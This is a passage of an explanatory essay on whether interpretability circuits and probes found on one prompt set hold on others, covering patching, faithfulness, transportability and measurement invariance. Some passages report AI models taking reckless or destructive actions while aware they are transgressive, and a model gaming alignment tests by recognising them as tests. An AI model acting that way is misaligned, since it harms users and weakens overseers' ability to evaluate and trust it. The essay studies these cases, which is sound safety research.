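# When a circuit found on one set of prompts is the same mechanism elsewhere

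## What is a circuit, and why ask whether it holds on other prompts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its main object of study is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's attention heads are mainly responsible for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI).

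The claim rests on a narrow set of prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with randomly chosen names, places and objects, each of them a single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). Every sentence mentions two people, then mentions one of them again as giving something to the other. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Later papers tend to speak of "the IOI circuit" without mentioning the templates. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to the assumption that each task in a given model has one stable circuit. Evidence from the templates alone can't show whether the same 26 heads also perform the task on other sentences.

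### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own, so a component in layer 9 can use a vector that a component in layer 3 added, even if nothing in between used or changed it.

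Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks both add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, gathers information mostly from the positions with large weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The head is said to "attend to" the tokens with large weights. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a layer of artificial neurons and adding the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

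Researchers represent the model as a graph, and a circuit is a small part of that graph. Each head and each MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output can reach the second. Because everything goes through a shared stream, each component receives the output of every component in earlier layers, so the graph has many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

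For the John-and-Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues proposed that the graph implements an algorithm simple enough to do by hand:

1. Find the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Three main groups of heads carry this out. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that a repetition has occurred and where. At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read that signal and reduce the name mover heads' attention to John. The name mover heads then attend to Mary instead and copy that name into the output. Four other groups make up the rest of the 26 heads. Two provide a second route for the repetition signal, one makes the correct answer less likely, and one consists of backup heads that take over the copying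 only when the regular name movers are disabled.

The 26 heads don't do all this alone. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, and when they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So when we say the heads perform the task, we mean they do so with the MLP blocks running, and we have not described what those blocks do.

### How researchers find a circuit

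*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most circuit studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, write a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and pick a number that measures it. For the John-and-Mary task, they usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the templates, and a difference of that size on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The researchers then decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into whole heads or single neurons, and start removing pieces.

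Removing a piece is called ablation. It means replacing the component's activation (the vector it outputs on a given prompt) with something that lacks the relevant information. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later components may depend on the activation's usual value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They used an average over many prompts instead. Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, copies the replacement from a run on a different prompt, so that the component at least receives a value the model really produces. A typical search with patching goes like this:

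1. Write a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt is the sentence about John and Mary. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to a third name, say "Sally", after which nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but swap in the corrupted activation of a single head or edge. If the logit difference drops, that piece was carrying something the behaviour depends on.
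4. Do the same for every piece, average over the dataset, and either prune the pieces with little effect or rank all of them and keep the top of the list.
5. Ablate everything outside the surviving subgraph at once, and measure how much of the behaviour is left.

Two automated methods for finding circuits recur in this literature. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph, works backwards from the output, and deletes each edge whose corruption changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effects of all edges from gradients taken at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, so it doesn't need a separate run for each edge. The resulting circuits can be very sparse. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly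 32,000 edges on a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

The choice of prompts affects more than the first step of this procedure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that patching detects only the components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because both prompts share those features. In the John-and-Mary task, swapping the two people's roles isolates where the model keeps the value and position of the indirect object, while replacing all the names reveals nearly every relevant component.

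Averages have the same property. Wang and colleagues computed theirs separately for each template, over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the template's grammar would survive the ablation. This is a sensible way to isolate how the model handles names, but it means that the "removed" parts of the model still supplied the grammar, and the circuit was tested only with that information present.

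*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), says that the corrupted input largely defines the task, so choosing the indirect object over the subject is a different task from choosing it over a random name. Step 4 then averages over the whole dataset. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that this treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation before anyone has checked that it is.

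### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Patching can run in either direction. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that a component can be one without the other. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so A is not sufficient. If C needs only one of the two, A is sufficient but not necessary.

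Real models contain both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads started copying the name. A strict test of necessity would therefore have excluded the heads that normally copy it.

Faithfulness applies the idea of sufficiency to a whole circuit. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The common formula is

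f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Say the full model favours Mary by 3.5, the fully ablated model by 0.5, and the circuit by 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour that the ablation destroyed. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can leave that range. A circuit that favours Mary by 3.8 scores 1.1, which typically means that the ablation removed components that were working against the answer, and one that favours her by 0.2 scores −0.1.

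Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, the difference between the model's performance and the circuit's. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% with 1% to 2% of the edges. There is no agreed threshold, and the number is somewhat suspect even on the prompts used to compute it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure was worse at reproducing the model's answers on held-out prompts. They attribute this partly to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not receive in the intact model.

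A second measure, Jaccard overlap, compares the contents of two circuits without considering behaviour. It is the number of items the circuits share divided by the number of items that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or about 0.43. Overlap takes little compute, but it is easy to read too much into it, because a missing connection can matter a great deal while barely changing the overlap. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG and its predecessor EAP both overlapped heavily in components with reference circuits found by causal interventions, yet the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

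### Probes and directions

Much of the safety work that people describe in the language of mechanisms involves no circuit at all. It uses probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "this request is harmful", from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the plainest kind, which takes the activation vector x at each of the prompt's n tokens, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

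score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The system adds a fixed offset to the score, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they require very little extra computation.

The weight vector w defines a direction in activation space along which the property seems to vary, with harmful requests towards one end and harmless ones towards the other. Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier, for instance by subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another. They can then add the vector to the model's activations, or remove it from them, to see whether the behaviour changes.

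A successful probe shows that information is present at some point in the model, but not that the model uses it. Intervening on a direction gives causal evidence, but doesn't show which components write the direction and which ones respond to it. A circuit is supposed to identify those components and the connections between them. The MIB benchmark has separate tracks for locating circuits and for locating a variable inside a hidden vector.

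Researchers fit both probes and circuits to particular prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy when moved to later versions of a model, but that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained afresh on each dataset still did well, so the information was still in the activations. But its relation to correctness had changed, so a probe fitted to the old relation no longer predicted correctness reliably.

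### What can change between two sets of prompts

A distribution is the population of inputs from which researchers draw a set of prompts. Saying that a circuit "fails on another distribution" can mean very different things, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
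| Wording | "At the store, where John had gone with Mary, John gave a drink to" |
| Input statistics | The original sentence with two very rare names |
| Task | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" |
| Setting | The original sentence at the end of a long, unrelated conversation |

Circuits can change even when only the wording does, which looks like the mildest of these changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which EAP-IG returned markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrased the prompts. Input statistics are how often particular words, lengths or patterns occur. Bayat Makou and colleagues isolated this factor by giving models a pure copying task and varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. MIB includes a milder version, a private test set for the John-and-Mary task with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

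It should not be surprising if a circuit for a task about names fails on a different task about years. If it worked there, we would have discovered that the two tasks share machinery. The line between a variant of a task and a new task is not sharp, however. Rai and colleagues count a sentence with three people as a more complex variant of the two-person task, but someone who defines the task by the three-step algorithm might well call it a new task.

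Setting covers everything around the input that can vary in real use, including the length of the context, any earlier turns of conversation, and whether someone is trying to defeat the system. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts, because training on long ones took far more compute, and found that existing designs failed on long inputs. New designs solved much of this problem. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved, and the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini have to handle all three conditions.

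Claims from interpretability now influence decisions about such systems. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the AI company Anthropic needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Readers will take this as a fact about the model, but the measurements come from a particular set of transcripts.

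The same goes for "the refusal mechanism" and "the deception circuit". A team might find the refusal mechanism on a list of harmful requests in English, and the deception circuit on lies that it instructed a model to tell. A safety case would then rely on both when a user writes in Yoruba, or two hundred turns into a coding session, or when a model misleads someone for a reason that the dataset doesn't cover. The team's datasets contain nothing like these inputs, so unless someone has checked them separately, it is only an assumption that the mechanisms are the same there.

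## What would have to stay the same, and what evidence could show it?

When people say that a circuit is the same on two sets of prompts, they mean more than that the model uses the same weights, which is true for every prompt. They mean that the same description of what the circuit does is true on both sets. A description such as "these heads copy the remaining name" summarizes what the heads did on the prompts that someone tried, and it may be false on others. We therefore have to say which description should hold on both sets before asking for evidence.

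### Levels of sameness

Researchers could compare mechanisms on at least five levels. For the John-and-Mary task, they look like this:

| Level | What has to match | In the John-and-Mary circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The heads, MLP blocks or neurons that matter | The same 26 heads |
| Edges | The connections between them | The S-inhibition heads still act on the name mover heads |
| Signals | The information that passes along the edges | "A name occurs twice, and here is where" |
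| Roles | What each part contributes | Some head or other copies the remaining name |
| Algorithm | The steps of the computation | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other |

A mechanism can be the same at one level of description and different at another. If the backup heads, rather than the name mover heads, copied "Mary" from the start on a second set of prompts, the algorithm and the roles would be the same, but the components and edges would differ. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 small picks a name. It would matter to someone who wants to stop the behaviour by removing the name mover heads, because removing them would have no effect on the second set.

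The heads and edges can also match while the signals differ. For example, the S-inhibition heads might pass on the position of the repeated name for one set of prompts and the name itself for the other. Jaccard overlap would not detect this difference, because it doesn't measure what passes along an edge.

### Comparing circuits across models

Most of the theory on this subject concerns different models, not different prompts. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. Trott treats each model, defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, as a sample from a population. The literal finding of a circuit study usually can't generalise. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a researcher who reports that heads 1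 and 2 of layer 4 track noun phrases. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if we retrained the model from a different random starting point, we would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to track noun phrases again.

Something less literal has to generalise, and Trott proposes five axes along which it might:

- **Functional:** components in both models meet the same functional definition. For instance, disabling them changes behaviour in similar ways.
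- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, and the others mainly add confidence that two circuits are the same. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, do well on the first four axes.

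Trott tested two of the axes on an even simpler mechanism, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The tests used Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size. Trott ran 16 training checkpoints of every model on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much each head attended to the previous token. The 1-back heads emerged at about the same time across the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

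These measurements describe where the heads attend, and Trott acknowledges that they don't establish what effect the heads have on the model's predictions. So the study supports the developmental axis and casts some doubt on the positional one, but it doesn't test the only necessary axis.

Trott mentions prompts only once, in a footnote, as something that could extend the definition of a model. Still, most of the axes carry over to one model on two distributions. Head numbers are no longer arbitrary, so we can ask whether the same heads matter on both. On the functional axis, we can test whether disabling those heads has the same effect, and on the relational axis, whether they still read from and write to the same components. If the developers have published checkpoints, we can also check whether the behaviour appears at the same point in training for both sets of prompts. Comparing weights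 would be pointless because they are identical, but the activations may still occupy different regions.

Trott's data include a small result of this kind, because the heads behaved much the same on all ten stories. But ten English stories are a narrow range of inputs, and attending to the previous token depends about as little on content as anything a head can do.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

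In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models run the same algorithm, even if nobody has worked out what that algorithm is. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of abstraction, and its implementations as the models it correctly describes. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

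Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample and compare hidden activations:

1. Take two models and make variants of each by ablating or altering components outside its circuit. Since those components don't affect the behaviour, each variant should still run the same algorithm as its parent.
2. Draw two variants of each model, run them all, and record their activations.
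3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. For a variant of the first model, check whether its sibling is at least as close to it as a variant of the second model is.
4. Make the same check starting from the second model, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

If s is the number of checks in which the sibling was at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

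Each of the n rounds contains two checks, and s is the number of checks in which the sibling is closer. Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the models share an algorithm, the sibling should be closer in about half the checks, so s is near n and congruity is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If the sibling is closer in 180 of the 200 checks in 100 rounds, congruity is 1 − |1.8 − 1| = 0.2.

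Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and compare the result with the right sequence, and two that look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer for each procedure and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure, 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and only 0.01 on average between sorting and counting. The 0.43 suggests that two algorithms can be partly the same. For example, sorting upwards and sorting downwards are the same method or different ones depending on how finely we describe them.

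On the John-and-Mary task, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method doesn't need the name of the algorithm, but it does need a circuit, and Sun and Toneva took theirs from those earlier studies. If a circuit omits a head that matters, some of the "variants" will no longer run the same algorithm.

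They also prove bounds on the distance D between two interpretations, which they define as the distance between their sets of implementations. If r is the distance between the two models' activations, then, with some simplification of the notation,

(r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

Here Δ is the largest difference between the models' outputs on the task. Each δ is the error of a linear map between a model's activations and its outputs, L limits how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes, and ω is the information lost by looking at activations instead of circuits. Each κ measures how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. The left side means that if the activations differ enough, the interpretations must differ. The right side can guarantee that the interpretations are the same only if κ is small. A vague interpretation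 has a large κ because it covers implementations with little in common, so similar activations are then weak evidence that the models share an interpretation.

The bounds also require that both models perform the same task, meaning the same set of inputs, and that the second interpretation has at least one implementation on the first model's circuit. Two prompt distributions have different inputs, so they don't meet the first requirement. We could get close with paraphrases by pairing each prompt with a reworded one that has the same correct answer, but we can't pair questions about law with requests for malware in this way.

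Sun and Toneva compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and labelling words by part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. The result is suggestive, but the bounds don't cover this comparison. The use of siblings as a baseline does carry over. Many circuits can fit one behaviour, so a difference between the circuits from two sets of prompts means little until we know how much two circuits from the same set differ.

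### What each kind of evidence licenses

Whichever level we choose, the evidence can be of very different kinds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify it with the causal ladder, a hierarchy of three kinds of question that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung doesn't license a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal:

| Rung | Question | What an answer licenses | What it does not license |
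|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Can we induce refusal by changing the activations? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it generalises to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused one | The same holds for other inputs |

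A correlation between a component's activations and refusal is weak evidence that the component causes refusal, because something else encoded in an earlier layer may influence both. Intervening on the component deals with this problem, but other components might produce the same effect, and the experiment covers only the prompts and edits the researchers used.

Counterfactual claims are about a single run, and Pearl's method for evaluating them has three steps: inferring what besides the activation determined the run's outcome, changing the activation, and calculating the new output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because it comes without a causal model of what to hold fixed. One could reply that nothing has to be inferred for a transformer, since anyone with the weights can rerun it on the same prompt and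 change one activation. Joshi and colleagues leave some room for this reply, because they list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as open.

For our question, the right-hand column matters more than this dispute. Claims on the top rung are about a single prompt, so moving up the ladder makes a causal claim stronger but not more general. A researcher could establish what would have stopped one jailbreak without learning what would stop another.

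Papers often blur the distinction. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung that the wording suggested. The wording was stronger than the evidence in about half the cases (53.5%), and a recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution. The figure is rough, because it falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count, and hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating.

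Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things along with any claim:

- The **estimand** is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For refusal, it might be the average change in the refusal rate, over a specified population of requests, after someone removes a certain direction from the activations.
- The **intervention class** is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. Removing a direction, adding it at double strength and replacing it with a value from another prompt are different manipulations, and they may give different answers.
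- The **equivalence class** is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart.

They illustrate the last of these with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. A set of prompts can hide differences in the same way. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, a direction for honesty and a direction for formality fit the data equally well. A second dataset with honest slang and formal lies would separate them. Testing on new prompts therefore also shows which of the hypotheses that fitted the old prompts was right.

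### Carrying a result to new prompts

Transportability is the name for the conditions under which a causal result carries over to a new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study the case where researchers can run an experiment in one population but can only observe the other. In their example, someone has run a trial in Los Angeles and wants to apply the results to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the solution is to reweight:

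P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The notation do(x) means the experimenters set the treatment themselves, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger people and 30 among older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the overall effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If 60% of people in New York are older, the overall effect there is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

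Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the ages are the same and New Yorkers merely learn the language earlier, but not if proficiency differs because the ages differ. The recorded data can look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone can't justify transport. We also need to know which mechanisms produce the difference between the populations.

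They encode this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. A causal effect in the second population is transportable if experimental and observational data from the first, together with observational data from the second, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. If every variable has a marker, we can learn nothing about New York from the trial in Los Angeles.

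For circuits, the two cities become two sets of prompts, the treatment becomes an ablation, and age becomes prompt length. If the ablation has the same effect at each length in both sets, we can measure those effects on the first set and reweight them to match the lengths in the second. But this condition is very close to what we were trying to find out. Transportability shows exactly what has to be the same for a conclusion to hold, but it can't prove that the mechanism is the same.

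Language models are also easier to test than cities, because anyone with access to the weights can repeat the ablation on the second set of prompts. We therefore need an argument about transport only for inputs that we can't sample yet, such as next year's jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They leave open whether transportability criteria could predict, before someone edits a model, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

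### Assumptions that papers leave out

Readers can't judge whether an assumption carries over to new prompts if nobody has written it down. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish validation, which reports what changed when someone intervened, from identification, which explains why the change points to this mechanism and not another. For activation patching, they list three identification assumptions:

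1. The circuit includes all the causal pathways.
2. Patching doesn't activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant.
3. The chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest.

A high faithfulness score is compatible with the failure of any of these.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None contained a test that could have falsified an assumption, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so partially. The other two papers were mainly about how such metrics fail.

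In a second audit, of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again report no dedicated section. They count 19 to 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two coders. They warn that the coders worked from abstracts and metadata, and that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

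Lin and Liu nevertheless regard the absence of dedicated sections as a robust finding. This is hard to accept for the 30 papers, because an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper has. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it included a search of the main texts, but it relied on a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

Under the proposed norm, researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the identification strategy, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. This seems sensible, but none of the three patching assumptions concerns the choice of prompts. The list needs a fourth item specifying the population of inputs for which the first three are supposed to hold.

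### Changing the level of description

Suppose we state our assumptions, test the circuit on new prompts, and find different components. We could conclude that the mechanism is different, or that we described it at the wrong level. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should take the second possibility seriously. They start from the premise that every result depends on how one measures, and add five principles:

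1. Treat the thing that is supposed to explain the behaviour, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Distinguish the roles of individual components from the way they depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays constant across conditions, and use the answer to reconsider the original choice of level.

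Several of these come from experience in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect shows that the region is relevant to singing but not what the region does.

In mice, silencing one side of a motor region disrupts the activity that prepares a movement, but the activity soon returns to normal. When researchers silence both sides, it doesn't recover in time for the movement. The comparison shows that the sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other's activity. Name mover heads and their backups pose a similar problem, which ablating one group at a time would not solve.

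Hu and colleagues' last principle is the most relevant to a change of prompts. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, individual features from sparse autoencoders may differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A researcher who looked only for the same components or features would report a failure to generalise and miss the algorithm or subspace that did.

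If we keep moving to higher-level descriptions, we will always find something that stays the same, because at a high enough level every circuit that outputs "Mary" is the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva describe the limiting case: if an interpretation specifies only the model's inputs and outputs, and we may map circuits onto it in any way we like, then every circuit implements it. So anyone who moves up a level after a failed comparison should say what the new description still rules out, and test that on fresh prompts. "Discard the repeated name and output the other" does rule things out, because it implies that the model should answer "John" if we change the repetition signal to point to Mary.

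### When a tool only has to work

Many researchers would object that all this is too much to ask. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, objective tasks chosen so that success is evidence of progress towards a safety goal.

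Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability's practical successes generally come from incomplete but useful understanding. Their main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a 0% rate of misalignment on the company's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to prove that the vector was the model's one true representation of being tested.

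For many purposes they are right. If a company wants a probe to flag cyberattack requests, it matters little what the probe reads, as long as it flags the right requests and someone keeps checking that it does. Kramár and colleagues didn't need a theory of identification to discover that existing probe designs failed on long inputs, because they could simply test them on long inputs.

The reply fails when nobody can do this checking. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on structure that also matters outside the task. DeepMind's team, for example, expected probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to generalise better to new distributions, and they mostly did not. A proxy task exposed the mistake, which is arguably a success for proxy tasks, but this was possible only because the researchers had labelled examples from the new distributions.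 There are no labels for deception that no one has detected yet.

The evidence we need also depends on what we want to conclude. The steering experiment is good evidence that Anthropic's tests were missing some misaligned behaviour, because a few genuine cases are enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. To show that, the vector would have to remove the model's awareness on every test and change nothing else, and Nanda and colleagues describe the fix as partial. A safety case usually needs this stronger kind of claim, that the rate is below some limit in settings the tests didn't cover.

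Finally, a tool can work in each of two settings, yet comparing its scores between them can still be misleading. Suppose a deception probe separates lies from honest answers in both ordinary chat and coding sessions, but its average score is 0.3 in chat and 0.6 in coding. The model may deceive people more often when it codes, or the probe may score code higher whether or not the model is lying. The probe's accuracy within each setting can't distinguish between these explanations. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they compare questionnaire scores between groups, so they test for measurement invariance.

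## How do psychologists check that a test measures the same thing in two groups?

Suppose groups A and B fill in the same anxiety questionnaire, and group B scores higher on average. Group B may be more anxious, or the two groups may be equally anxious but answer some questions differently. Perhaps a translator chose a milder word for "afraid", or many people in group B work night shifts and would report trouble sleeping even if they were calm. As Hirschfeld and von Brachel point out in a tutorial, we can't tell from the average scores which explanation is right.

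We can rule out the second explanation if the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the score, w is the person's level of the trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know how anxious someone is, knowing their group doesn't further help us predict their score. The groups can still differ in how anxious they are, and therefore in their overall distributions of scores.

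The condition always applies to a particular way of dividing people into groups. A test that meets it for men and women can fail it once we also divide each sex by age. Psychologists can't check the condition directly because they can't observe the trait, w. They have to infer w from the same answers whose meaning is in question, which requires a model.

### The factor model

The usual model treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait plus noise. For people in group g,

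x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε

- x is the list of a person's answers, one for each item on the questionnaire.
- η (eta) is the person's level of the trait, also known as the factor. Meredith's w plays the same part in the definition above.
- Λ_g (capital lambda) contains the loadings. An item's loading is the number of points by which the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit.
- τ_g (tau) contains the intercepts. An item's intercept is the expected answer of someone whose trait level is 0.
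- ε (epsilon) contains the residuals, which are whatever else affects each answer, such as a misreading or a circumstance that matters only for that item. They average 0, and θ is the variance of an item's residual.

If a questionnaire measures several traits, η is a list and Λ has a column for each of them. With a single trait, the model makes predictions about two things that we can observe in each group. If κ is the group's average trait level and φ is the variance of the trait, then

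average of item j = τ_j + λ_j κ

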